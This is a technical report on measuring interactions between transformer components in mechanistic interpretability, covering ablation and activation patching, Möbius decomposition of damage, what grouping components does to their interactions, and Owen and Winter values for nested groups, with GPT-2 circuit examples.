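# Grouping model components to make their interactions measurable

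## Component interactions and the cost of measuring them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of it studies transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token position. Its layers run in order, and each has several attention heads, which move information between positions, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from the stream and add their results to it. The model then uses the stream's final state to compute logits, one score for every token that could come next.

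A *component* is any part of such a network that a researcher can intervene on separately. Researchers choose the scale. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a model as a graph whose nodes can be as coarse as whole layers or as fine as single neurons. Components can also be learned features, which are patterns that an auxiliary network, often a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the model's activations (the numbers its components output on a given input).

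Researchers usually find out what a component does by disabling it and watching the output. This works well if components act independently, but often they don't. Two attention heads may do the same job, so that disabling one changes nothing but disabling both makes the answer wrong. Finding this interaction requires disabling the two together, and a large model has far too many combinations to test. Treating groups of components as single units is one way to reduce the number.

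### Ablation and activation patching

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution to the network's computation. The researcher replaces the component's activation with another value, runs the later layers on the altered stream, and compares the output with that of an untouched run. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists the replacement values in use: zeros, the component's mean activation over a dataset, or its activation on another input.

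Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, and later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy, suspected this was the reason, and used means instead. A mean removes what varies across the reference sentences, such as which name a head outputs, and keeps what stays constant, such as the fact that it outputs a name. Zeros and means can push the model into states that no real text produces, which is the argument for using a value from another input.

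*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Zeroing an activation disturbs everything it carries, such as that the text is English, that it states a fact, and which landmark it names. To isolate the landmark, the researcher runs a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", saves its activations, and then runs the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation in place of the original. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the component carries information about the landmark. This method does not detect components that respond to both prompts in the same way, even if the model needs them.

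The swap can go in either direction. *Noising* corrupts a clean run by inserting an activation from the Louvre prompt while the model processes the Colosseum prompt. It tests whether a component is necessary by checking whether the swap breaks the answer. *Denoising* restores a corrupted run by inserting an activation from the Colosseum prompt while the model processes the Louvre prompt. It tests whether a component is sufficient by checking whether the swap brings "Rome" back.

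Corrupting components and restoring them can give very different results. If the output needs only one of two heads, corrupting either does nothing, because the other is enough to produce it, and restoring either recovers the output. If the output needs both heads, corrupting either breaks it, and restoring one alone may do nothing because the other is still corrupt. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that when components follow one another, restoring a late one can recover the behaviour by itself, because its saved activation already reflects clean versions of everything before it.

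Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the difference between a component's noising and denoising effects equals its interaction with the rest of the model. They ranked all the heads of several models by each effect. On a subject–verb agreement task, where the clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. On a task about comparing years, in GPT-2 XL, the correlation was 0.10. The interactions can therefore be negligible or large enough to reorder nearly all the heads, depending on the model and on how much the prompts differ.

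### Damage and interaction

Let *d(S)*, the *damage*, be the fall in the chosen output measure when the researcher ablates every component in the set S together. The *interaction* of two components is the part of their joint damage that their separate damages leave unexplained:

I(A,B) = d(A and B together) − d(A) − d(B)

Two invented heads, with 1 standing for total loss of the behaviour, show the basic patterns.

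| Pattern | d(A) | d(B) | d(A and B) | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups: either head can do the job | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Serial path: B works on what A supplies | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Scores for single heads are misleading in both rows. Backup heads look useless, and heads on a serial path look twice as important as they are, because each head's score counts the same loss.

Measured cases are less clean. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and measured how strongly the model preferred endings above 32 to the rest. Counting layers from zero, ablating the MLP of layer 1 reduced this preference by 0.374 logits, and ablating that of layer 2 reduced it by 0.517. Ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate reductions. This interaction of +0.216 means that the two MLPs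 partly substitute for each other. The interaction between the MLPs of layers 0 and 2 was −0.391, as expected if the later one depends on the earlier. These figures come from mean ablation. Using values from a corrupted prompt as the replacement changed the two interactions slightly, to +0.194 and −0.429.

Two heads in the same layer do not receive each other's output, so they can interact only through later nonlinear computation. If everything after them were linear, the damage from ablating both would equal the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Heads in different layers can interact even in a fully linear network, because ablating the later head also removes any effect the earlier head has through it.

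Pairs do not exhaust the matter either. Suppose three heads can each do a job alone. Ablating any one or any two costs nothing, so all three pairwise interactions are 0, yet ablating all three costs 1. That remainder is a *higher-order interaction*, the part of a joint effect of three or more components that no smaller subset accounts for. For three components it is

I(A,B,C) = d(ABC) − d(AB) − d(AC) − d(BC) + d(A) + d(B) + d(C)

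and the pattern of alternating signs continues for larger sets. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use the general form, in which the joint effect of any set is the sum of the separate effects and all the interactions within it. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, give a harder example, an output that reports whether an odd number of three random binary inputs equal 1. Several standard pair scores return zero for every pair of inputs, although the output depends on all three.

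### Opposite names for the same sign

Researchers differ on which sign they call "redundancy" and which they call "synergy", sometimes even when their formulas are identical. Heimersheim and Nanda call backup heads redundant, and backup heads give a positive I. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, also subtracts the separate effects from the joint effect, but calls a positive result "coupling" and a negative one "redundancy", on the reasoning that overlapping components make the joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Its one clear case is a value of −1.806 between attention heads and selected MLP units in AlphaMed-8B, from a single unreplicated measurement.

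*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a transformer for particle-physics data, also labels negative values redundancy. For the most extreme of the 15 pairs among six heads, ablating both heads together caused 0.732 of damage, while the damage from ablating each alone summed to 2.244. Backups in the sense above cannot produce this result. Neither can a simple serial path, because ablating at least one of the two heads alone must cause 1.122 or more of damage, so ablating the other as well undoes part of the loss. A negative I therefore does not prove that two components lie on one path.

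The sign also flips when researchers count the components that are present instead of those that are missing. Let v(S) be the model's performance with only the components in S intact, and set v to 0 when none are. For the backup pair, v(A), v(B) and v(A and B) are all 1, so v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) is −1, the negative of I. Aghilar and colleagues report that such scores are commonly read as synergy if positive and redundancy if negative. On that scale, the label agrees with Heimersheim and Nanda's usage. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use both sign conventions in one paper. Their score for pairs equals I, while their score for a single component against the rest of the model has the opposite sign and tends to be negative where other components can compensate for a loss.

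From here on, this report applies the formula for I to damage. *Backup redundancy* corresponds to a positive interaction and *serial dependence* to a negative one.

Another approach is to divide the total effect among the components. The *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory, adds the components one at a time, records how much each improves performance when it is added, and averages over all possible orders. With two backups, the first head added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each averages ½ across the two orders. On the serial path, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each again averages ½. In terms of damage, A's share is d(A) + I(A,B)/2, which is 0 + ½ for the backups and 1 − ½ for the path. The shares always sum to the total effect, whereas the effects of single ablations may not, but a reader can't distinguish the two patterns from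 the shares alone.

### What exhaustive measurement costs

Ablating each new set of components requires another forward pass, or run of the model on the prompt. GPT-2 small, still a standard test subject in interpretability research, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Its 144 heads form 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs. Measuring every pairwise interaction takes one pass per pair, one per head, and one with nothing ablated. That makes 10,441 passes per prompt, or more than ten million for a thousand prompts. Treating the 12 heads of each layer as one unit reduces this to 66 pairs and 79 passes per prompt.

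Computing interactions of every order, or exact Shapley values, requires evaluating every subset of components. The 144 heads have 2^144 subsets, about 2 × 10^43. The 12 layers have 2^12, or 4,096, which can be evaluated in an afternoon on modest hardware. Aghilar and colleagues enumerated all 1,024 subsets of the ten units in their GPT-2 experiment.

When components are finer, even ablating them one at a time takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues report 2.7 billion neuron nodes for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, counting each neuron once per token position. Those nodes form roughly 3.6 × 10^18 pairs. Gradient-based methods such as attribution patching estimate single effects with much less compute.

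Gong and colleagues reduce the number of passes in another way. They ablate a chosen set of components, then measure how much the effect of each remaining component changes. This change is the sum of the component's interactions of every order with that set, and the number of passes grows linearly with the number of remaining components. However, the method doesn't measure each interaction separately, and researchers have to choose the set beforehand.

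### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence on grouped components comes from one small task, *indirect object identification* (IOI). The model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

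They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which fall into seven classes. A circuit is a subset of components responsible for a particular behaviour. This one detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the name that remains.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the repeated name to the position after its first occurrence |
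| Induction | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route, with the help of previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Help to supply the name when the name movers are missing |

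Some classes are more clearly defined than others. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backup name movers by selecting heads outside the other classes whose direct effect exceeded 2% after the name movers were removed, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers in the intact model. Three heads in the induction and duplicate-token classes show a less distinct version of the attention pattern that defines their class. Any analysis that treats the classes as units depends on these decisions about which heads to include.

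Grouping the 26 heads into seven classes reduces the number of pairs from 325 to 21 and the number of subsets from about 67 million to 128. Wang and colleagues considered a search over all subsets of the circuit intractable, so they tested random subsets, whole classes, and sets that a greedy search built one head at a time.

Head classes group components by function, so researchers must work out the functions first. Grouping by layer, or by windows of consecutive layers, does not require this knowledge because the architecture sets the boundaries. For learned features, which can be far more numerous than heads, researchers cluster those that seem to play the same role. Hierarchies nest small groups inside larger ones, so researchers can measure the large groups first and examine smaller ones only where it seems worthwhile. All of these methods save passes by not ablating the members of a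 group separately, which changes the interactions that can be measured.

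## What merging components does to their interactions

For any network and output measure, each interaction between merged groups of components is a sum of interactions between their members. Writing the damage of a set as a sum of separate terms helps show why.

### One term for every subset

The damage d(S) splits into one term, m(T), for every non-empty subset T of S:

d(S) = sum of m(T) over all non-empty subsets T of S

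For a single component, m(A) is just d(A). For two or three components, m(T) is the interaction I from the previous section. Working up from single components, each m(T) is whatever part of d(T) the terms of T's smaller subsets leave over. The damages therefore determine every term, and only one such split exists. In closed form,

m(T) = sum of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × d(R) over all subsets R of T

where |T| is the number of components in T. This step from d to m is the *Möbius transform*. Game theorists apply it to the value that players create by working together. They also call the terms Harsanyi dividends, as *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) notes. An everyday case, from *A Mereological Approach to Higher-Order Structure in Complex Systems* (2024), is a pair of shoes, which may be worth more than twice as much as one shoe. The surplus is the pair's term.

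The split requires no assumptions about how the network works. Ten components have 1,023 non-empty subsets. Each subset has one damage value and one term, and the full list of either is enough to compute the other.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove this decomposition for activation patching in a theorem on multi-component interaction. They call m(T) a "cross-component interaction" when T has two or more members. To prove the theorem, they write out the sum of all the terms and count how often each measured output occurs. An output from a run with only some of the set corrupted occurs equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the difference between the untouched run and the run with the whole set corrupted.

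They then split each single effect further, into the component's denoising effect and its interaction with the rest of the model. They worry that most circuit studies score heads one at a time and then use those scores to choose a set to ablate. Single scores contain none of the cross-component terms, so they may not predict the effect of ablating the whole set.

### The quotient game and the merging rule

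The theorem applies to one choice of components at a time. Comparing two choices, such as heads and whole layers, starts with a *partition*, a division of the components into groups that do not overlap and together include every component. In the *quotient game*, each group counts as one player, wholly intact or wholly ablated. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, use this construction for the input variables of prediction models. They define the value of a set of groups as the value of the union of their members. In terms of damage, if R is a set of groups,

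D(R) = d(all members of the groups in R)

The number of sets to evaluate falls from 2^n for n components to 2^k for k groups.

D is a damage function in its own right, with groups as its players, so it has Möbius terms of its own. Call them M(R). The merging rule gives them in terms of the original ones:

M(R) = sum of m(T) over every T that touches exactly the groups in R

A set T touches a group if at least one member of T belongs to the group. Suppose group A contains a1 and a2, and group B contains only b. Then M(A,B) = m(a1,b) + m(a2,b) + m(a1,a2,b).

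The proof starts from the decomposition above, which gives D(R) as the sum of m(T) over every T whose members all lie in the groups of R. For each such T, let Q be the set of groups that contain at least one member of T, so Q lies within R. Sorting the terms by Q turns D(R) into a sum of subtotals, one for each Q within R. This is a Möbius decomposition of D, and D has only one, so the subtotal for each Q is M(Q).

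This result is a special case of Rota's Galois connection theorem, which *A Categorical Approach to Möbius Inversion via Derived Functors* (2024) traces to Gian-Carlo Rota's work of 1964. Gülen and McCleary (2022), in *Galois Connections in Persistent Homology*, prove a version for use in topology in four lines. The theorem requires two maps that form a Galois connection. For merging, one map takes a set of components T to the groups that contain any member of T, and the other takes a set of groups R to all the components in those groups. These maps form a Galois connection because the groups containing members of T are all in R exactly when every member of T belongs to a group in R.

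The groups must not overlap. If two groups share some heads, ablating either group removes the shared heads, so subtracting each group's damage from the damage of ablating both together subtracts the shared heads' damage twice. The measured interaction is then too low by the damage of the shared heads, and two groups that do not interact can appear to depend on each other in series.

The previous section described a special case, in which Gong and colleagues ablate a set of components and measure the change in one remaining component's effect. They are measuring M for two groups, one of which has a single member.

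### What the sums keep and lose

A group's own effect, d(G), is the sum of all the terms inside the group, both single effects and interactions. For a layer of 12 heads, that is 4,095 terms. The interaction between two such layers is the sum of all terms that involve heads from both, which is 4,095 × 4,095, or about 16.8 million terms. These sums are exact, but they don't determine the values of the individual terms.

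Merging can also lower, but never raise, the order of an interaction, meaning the number of players it involves. A set of three components spans at most three groups, and fewer if two of its members share a group. In the earlier example of three heads that can each do a job alone, the only non-zero term is a third-order interaction of +1. Merging two of the heads turns it into a pairwise interaction of +1 between the new group and the third head. Merging all three turns it into a single effect of 1. A pairwise study of groups can therefore detect higher-order effects that a pairwise study of their members would miss, but a pairwise interaction between groups may involve more than two components. If three groups interact, there must be at least one interaction among three or more components.

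If the interaction between groups is non-zero, at least one set of components that touches exactly those groups must interact, because the group interaction is the sum of those sets' interactions. If the sum is positive, at least one of those interactions is positive. A sum of zero may mean that none of the sets interact or that large interactions of opposite sign cancel.

If all the terms had the same sign, a merged interaction of zero would show that every term was zero. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, call a game *positive* when none of its terms is negative. Transformers do not reliably meet this condition. In the earlier measurements on years, the MLP of layer 2 had interactions of −0.391 with that of layer 0 and +0.216 with that of layer 1. If the MLPs of layers 0 and 1 were merged, the new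 unit's interaction with the MLP of layer 2 would be −0.175 plus the third-order term for all three. A researcher could not tell from this total that one of the pairs consists of partial substitutes.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues applied their theorem to two much larger units, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the other 118 heads of GPT-2 small. They took replacement activations from prompts without a repeated name and averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other heads lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 heads together lowered it by only 3.68, so the interaction was −2.52 (from unrounded figures).

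By the merging rule, that one number is the sum of nearly all the 2 × 10^43 terms for sets of heads in the model. At least one term must be negative, but the measurements don't identify which, or how many positive terms it outweighs. They do show that the other heads' effect depends on the circuit. Ablating these heads hurts the model's performance while the circuit is intact, but raises the logit difference by 1.08 once the circuit is removed, so without the circuit they were pushing the model towards the wrong name.

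Averaging over prompts can also cancel interactions. An interaction that is positive on half the prompts and equally negative on the rest averages to zero. In the IOI circuit, ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so this cancellation did not happen, at least for the main result.

### One network, three partitions

Four invented components show how far the choice of groups can change the result. Ablating a1 or a2 alone does no damage, and ablating b1 or b2 alone does 1 each. Three pairs interact:

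- m(a1,a2) = +2
- m(a1,b1) = +0.6
- m(a2,b2) = −0.6

All other interactions are zero. The following mechanism could produce these numbers. Components a1 and a2 back each other up on a job worth 2. Component a1 can also do part of b1's work if b1 is missing. Component a2 adds something misleading to the residual stream, which b2 normally removes. Ablating b2 alone does damage of 1, of which 0.6 comes from leaving the misleading part in place. Ablating a2 as well eliminates that 0.6.

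Four components allow three partitions into two pairs:

| Partition | Damage of each group | Interaction | Damage of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a1,a2} and {b1,b2} | 2 and 2 | 0 | 4 |
| {a1,b1} and {a2,b2} | 1.6 and 0.4 | +2 | 4 |
| {a1,b2} and {a2,b1} | 1 and 1 | +2 | 4 |

In the first partition, the +2 interaction between a1 and a2 becomes part of their group's own damage, and the +0.6 and −0.6 interactions are both between the groups, where they cancel. In the second partition, the +0.6 is inside one group and raises its damage from 1 to 1.6, the −0.6 is inside the other and lowers its damage to 0.4, and the +2 is between the groups. In the third partition, there are no interactions inside the groups, so each group's damage is the sum of its members' separate damages.

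A researcher who used the first partition would report two equally important modules that work independently. One who used the second would report a major and a minor module with strong redundancy between them. Each report would accurately describe its own quotient game, and the total damage is 4 either way, so it gives no reason to prefer one partition. Splitting {a1,a2} again while keeping {b1,b2} together would reveal the cancellation, because a1's interaction with {b1,b2} is +0.6 and a2's is −0.6. Splitting a group this way is one way to test whether it behaves as one unit.

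Kępczyński and Skibski object to merging on similar grounds. In their example, players A and B together create one unit of a good, C and D together create another, and nobody creates anything alone. If A and B merge, the new player creates a unit by itself, and the only remaining interaction is between C and D. If A and C merge instead, the new player creates nothing alone but interacts with both B and D. The merged player's Shapley value is 1 in both cases, even though losing A and B stops production of one unit and losing A and C stops production of both.

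The Union Shapley value, an alternative to merging, leaves the players separate. It scores a group by dividing each term that includes any of the group's players by the number of players in that term, then adding the results. This gives ½ to the pair A and B, and 1 to the pair A and C. The difference comes from counting the term for A and B only once, even when both belong to the group. The Union Shapley value is a more informative measure than the merged score of what would be lost with a group, but computing it exactly requires the terms for individual players, which merging was meant to avoid measuring.

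### Backups inside one group

The same arithmetic is also the main argument for grouping. Ablating a1 and a2 individually gives each a score of zero, so a researcher who ranked components one at a time would discard both. Ablating them together causes damage of 2, half the total.

Refining the single-component scores cannot replace this measurement. Gong and colleagues construct a model in which a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect, which is zero. Any score built from these quantities must rank the two equally. They differ only after the researcher ablates the component that the backup stands in for.

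The group must contain all the backups, however. If any one of five components can do a job alone, only ablating all five does damage, so the whole effect falls in the five-way interaction term and a group of four scores zero. Real backups usually compensate only in part, but an incomplete group can still look far less important than it is. On indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, Gong and colleagues found that ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers changed the margin between the correct name and its competitor, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because the eight backup name movers compensated. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

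A group score also does not show which members matter. Adding an irrelevant head to {a1,a2}, for example, leaves the damage at 2. Dividing the score among the members requires a further rule, such as the Owen value. Merging also hides redundancy. A group of two backups with damage of 2 has the same score as a group in which one head accounts for all the damage, even though only the backups can still function after losing either head.

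### Restoring instead of corrupting

All the figures for the four components come from ablating parts of an intact network. A researcher can also start with everything ablated and restore components, which can give different single effects and interactions. For example, if two components back each other up on a job worth 2, ablation gives each a single effect of 0 and the pair an interaction of +2, while restoration gives each a single effect of 2 and the pair an interaction of −2.

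In general, if N is the set of all components, restoring S recovers

r(S) = d(N) − d(N without S)

Every term that lies wholly outside S appears in both damages and cancels. What remains is the sum of m(T) over every T that touches S. A component's single ablation effect contains none of its interactions, and its single restoration effect contains all of them, of every order. For the four invented components the two methods give different rankings:

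| Component | Damage when ablated alone | Recovery when restored alone |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| a2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| b1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| b2 | 1 | 0.4 |

The interaction between two components also changes when a researcher restores components instead of ablating them. It becomes minus the sum of m(T) over every T that contains both. With three backups for a job worth 1, every pair has an interaction of 0 under ablation and −1 under restoration, because the sum for each pair includes the third-order term.

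The merging rule also holds for r(S), since the proof does not depend on what the numbers measure. When two groups together include every component, restoration reverses the sign of their interaction. Under restoration, the interaction is still 0 for the first partition of the four components and is −2 for the second. Switching from ablation to restoration therefore does not reveal the cancellation between {a1,a2} and {b1,b2}.

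In activation patching the correspondence is looser, because denoising inserts a saved clean activation, whereas a restored component works with whatever input it receives. The arithmetic is still exact for a single head and everything that bypasses it, if both count as units whose activations come from either the clean run or the corrupted one. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for each head in the IOI circuit. Head 9 of layer 9, a name mover, had a noising effect of 0.294, which ranked twelfth of 144 heads, and a denoising effect of 2.575, which ranked first. The difference, +2.281, is the head's interaction with the rest of the model, and its positive sign indicates backup redundancy.

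An induction head in layer 5 showed the reverse, with a noising effect of 1.082 and a denoising effect of 0.020, which gives an interaction of −1.062. It ranked second by noising and nineteenth by denoising. Because the corrupted prompts contained no repeated name, the later heads that normally use this head's signal could make almost no use of it.

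## Owen values and nested groups

The *Owen value*, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, divides a total effect among groups and then divides each group's share among its members.

### Orders that keep groups together

The Shapley value averages a component's marginal effects over all orders, while the Owen value averages them only over orders that keep the members of each group together. A researcher can draw such an order at random by shuffling the groups and then shuffling the members within each group.

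Suppose a model needs component c and at least one of two backups, a1 and a2, and the groups are {a1,a2} and {c}. Restoring the components one at a time gives six possible orders:

| Order | Component that completes the job | Keeps a1 and a2 together |
|---|---|---|
| a1, a2, c | c | yes |
| a2, a1, c | c | yes |
| c, a1, a2 | a1 | yes |
| c, a2, a1 | a2 | yes |
| a1, c, a2 | c | no |
| a2, c, a1 | c | no |

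Component c completes the job in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3, and each backup gets 1/6. Averaging over only the four orders that keep the two backups together gives c 1/2 and each backup 1/4. Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, lists the same four orders for a three-player game and also gets 1/4.

Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, obtains both sets of shares for a model with two interchangeable input features, and argues that the Owen shares fit the way such a model works. Adding more backups strengthens his case. With ten backups, c's Shapley value rises to 10/11 and the backups share the remaining 1/11, although the model still needs both of its stages. The Owen value still gives each stage 1/2. However, the Shapley value reflects more strongly that c is the only component whose loss alone breaks the model.

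He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, restate the general formula. Let component i belong to a group G of s members, in a partition into k groups. In terms of damage,

Ow(i) = sum over R and S of w(R) × w(S) × [d(R, S and i together) − d(R and S together)]

Here R runs over all sets of groups other than G, each taken whole, and S runs over all subsets of G's other members. The weights are

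w(R) = |R|! × (k − |R| − 1)! / k!

w(S) = |S|! × (s − |S| − 1)! / s!

where |R| is the number of groups in R and |S| the number of components in S. The first weight is the probability that exactly the groups in R come before G in a random order. The second is the probability that exactly the members in S come before i within G.

A component's Owen value is the same whether the researcher ablates components from an intact model or restores them to a fully ablated one. The recovery from restoring i in one order equals the damage from ablating i in the reversed order. Reversing an order keeps each group together, so the average over the allowed orders is the same. For the four invented components of the previous section, ablation and restoration produced different rankings, but the Shapley values are 1.3 for a1 and b1 and 0.7 for a2 and b2 either way. Each value is halfway between the component's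 ablation and restoration scores because that network has no interactions among three or more components.

### The axioms behind the formula

Owen showed that his value is the only rule that satisfies five axioms, which He and colleagues list:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the total effect.
- Additivity: if one output measure is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs.
- Null player: a component that never changes the output gets nothing.
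- Symmetry within groups: two members of a group with identical marginal effects get equal shares.
- Symmetry between groups: two groups with identical marginal effects in the quotient game get equal totals.

Additivity is convenient in interpretability. A component's share of the average damage over a thousand prompts is the average of its shares on the individual prompts, and its share of a logit difference is its share of one logit minus its share of the other.

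Symmetry between groups is easier to dispute because it ignores group size. If one head and a layer of 12 heads have the same marginal effects in the quotient game, the head receives as much as the whole layer. He et al. show that a weaker axiom is enough. It requires two groups to receive equal totals only when no member of either group contributes anything unless every member of the other is present. This axiom, the other four and a further condition on comparisons between games again uniquely determine the Owen value.

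Under these rules, the Owen values of a group's members sum to the group's Shapley value in the quotient game. The members arrive consecutively in every permitted order, so their marginal effects add up to the effect of adding the whole group at once. The groups arrive in a uniformly random order, so the average of this effect over the permitted orders is the group's Shapley value.

Ordinary Shapley values lack this property, as Miroshnikov and colleagues note. In the example above, the two backups' Shapley values sum to 1/3, but the pair treated as a single player has a Shapley value of 1/2.

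### When grouping changes the shares

Splitting damage into one term m(T) for every set T shows exactly when a partition matters. By additivity, each term can be divided separately. In any given order, m(T) enters the total when the last member of T is added, so this member receives all of it.

When the order keeps groups together, each group that T touches is equally likely to come last. Within the last group, each of T's members is equally likely to be the last one added. The term is therefore split equally among the groups it touches, and then equally among its members in each:

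share of m(T) for component i = m(T) / (g × h)

where g is the number of groups that T touches and h is the number of T's members in i's own group. The Shapley value divides the same term by |T|.

The Owen and Shapley values both split an interaction between two components equally, whether the components share a group (g = 1, h = 2) or not (g = 2, h = 1). The two values can differ only when an interaction involves three or more components and has more members in one of the groups it touches than in another.

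If a1, a2 and b1 have an interaction of 1.2, and the groups are {a1,a2} and {b1,b2}, the Shapley value gives 0.4 to each of the three. The Owen value gives 0.6 to each group, so a1 and a2 get 0.3 each and b1 gets 0.6. For an interaction among all four components, both rules would give each component a quarter of the total, because the groups are the same size.

The four invented components looked different under each of their three partitions, but their Owen values are the same under all three because the network has no higher-order interactions. If a head's Owen and Shapley values differ, at least one higher-order interaction must exist. Equal values don't rule out such interactions, because the differences from several of them can cancel.

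In practice, values based on nested groups may differ little from exact Shapley values. Fulop compared the two for a model that predicts house prices from eight features, and they were close for most of the 100 predictions he plotted. Such agreement is less likely in models with several backups for the same job, because this redundancy produces higher-order interactions.

### Two ways to score a group

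A researcher can use the Shapley value to score a whole group in two ways. One is to treat each group as a single player and compute its Shapley value in the quotient game. The other is to add up the Shapley values of the group's individual components. For the interaction of 1.2, the group {a1,a2} scores 0.6 by the first method and 0.8 by the second.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, argue for treating groups as players. They work with the input features of prediction models, but their argument also applies to components. The resulting scores are Shapley values of the game between groups, so they keep the usual guarantees at that level, such as equal scores for groups with equal effects. Summing the scores of the individual features in each group also gives group scores that add up to the total, but these generally aren't the Shapley values of the game between groups.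 They also take far longer to compute, because every feature needs its own calculation. With 50 features in five groups, treating the groups as players reduces the number of terms in each Shapley sum by a factor of 2^45, or about 3.5 × 10^13.

Jullum and colleagues prove that the scores agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. For ablation, it is enough that no interaction crosses a group boundary. Interactions that cross a boundary also cause no disagreement if they are spread evenly over the groups they involve.

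Statistical dependence matters because Jullum and colleagues fill in missing features with what the known ones predict. Miroshnikov and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies x2 by x3 and ignores x1, where x1 is correlated with x2. If x2 is missing, x1 partly predicts it, so the features have a three-way interaction that is not in the model's formula. The group {x1,x2} then has different scores under the two methods.

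Adding up individual values also has advantages, although Jullum and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to prefer it. Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that a new partition requires new quotient-game values, and that these values don't help to compute scores for individual features. Once a researcher has the individual Shapley values, scoring any grouping takes only addition. A group's summed score also doesn't depend on how the features outside it are grouped. In the example, by contrast, the quotient-game value of b1 as its own group is 0.4 if a1 and a2 are separate players and 0.6 if they are merged, although the model is the same.

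The choice therefore depends on what the groups are for. If they are the units whose roles a researcher wants to compare, such as layers or stages of a circuit, the quotient game is the natural basis. If they are labels for summarising results, particularly when several clusterings are plausible, summed values are easier to compare. Owen values go with the quotient game because they score individual members without changing the groups' totals.

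### Groups inside groups

Heads belong to layers, and layers can be grouped into larger blocks. Winter (1989), in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation*, extended the Owen value to such hierarchies. The *Winter value* uses only orderings that keep the members of each group together at every level. To produce one, a researcher shuffles the largest groups, then the subgroups inside each, and so on down to single components.

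Besner (2020), in *Values for level structures with polynomial-time algorithms*, writes the result as a division of interaction terms. At each level, a term is split equally among the subgroups it touches. With one level of groups the Winter value is the Owen value, and with none it is the Shapley value. The table divides an interaction of 1.2 among four components, a1, a2, a3 and b:

| Groups | a1 | a2 | a3 | b |
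|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| {a1,a2,a3} and {b} (Owen) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The same, with {a1,a2} as a subgroup (Winter) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Adding the subgroup changes the individual scores of a1, a2 and a3, but they still add up to 0.6. In general, a group's total depends on the levels above it and not on how its members are subdivided. A researcher can therefore score large groups first and subdivide only the interesting ones later, without revising the first scores. Any hierarchy still splits a pairwise interaction equally between its two components, because it separates them at only one level.

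### Two alternatives to Owen's rule

Miroshnikov and colleagues compare the Owen value with other two-stage rules. The *two-step Shapley value* first gives each component its Shapley value within its own group, as if no other group existed. It then takes the group's Shapley value in the quotient game, subtracts the group's effect alone, and divides the result equally among the group's members.

Member shares still sum to the group's Shapley value, but members can receive credit for interactions they play no part in. In the example of the 1.2 interaction among a1, a2 and b1, all four components get 0.3 even though b2 contributes nothing, so the rule violates the null player axiom. It also spreads pairwise interactions between groups over every member of both groups, so it can differ from the Shapley value even when there are no higher-order interactions.

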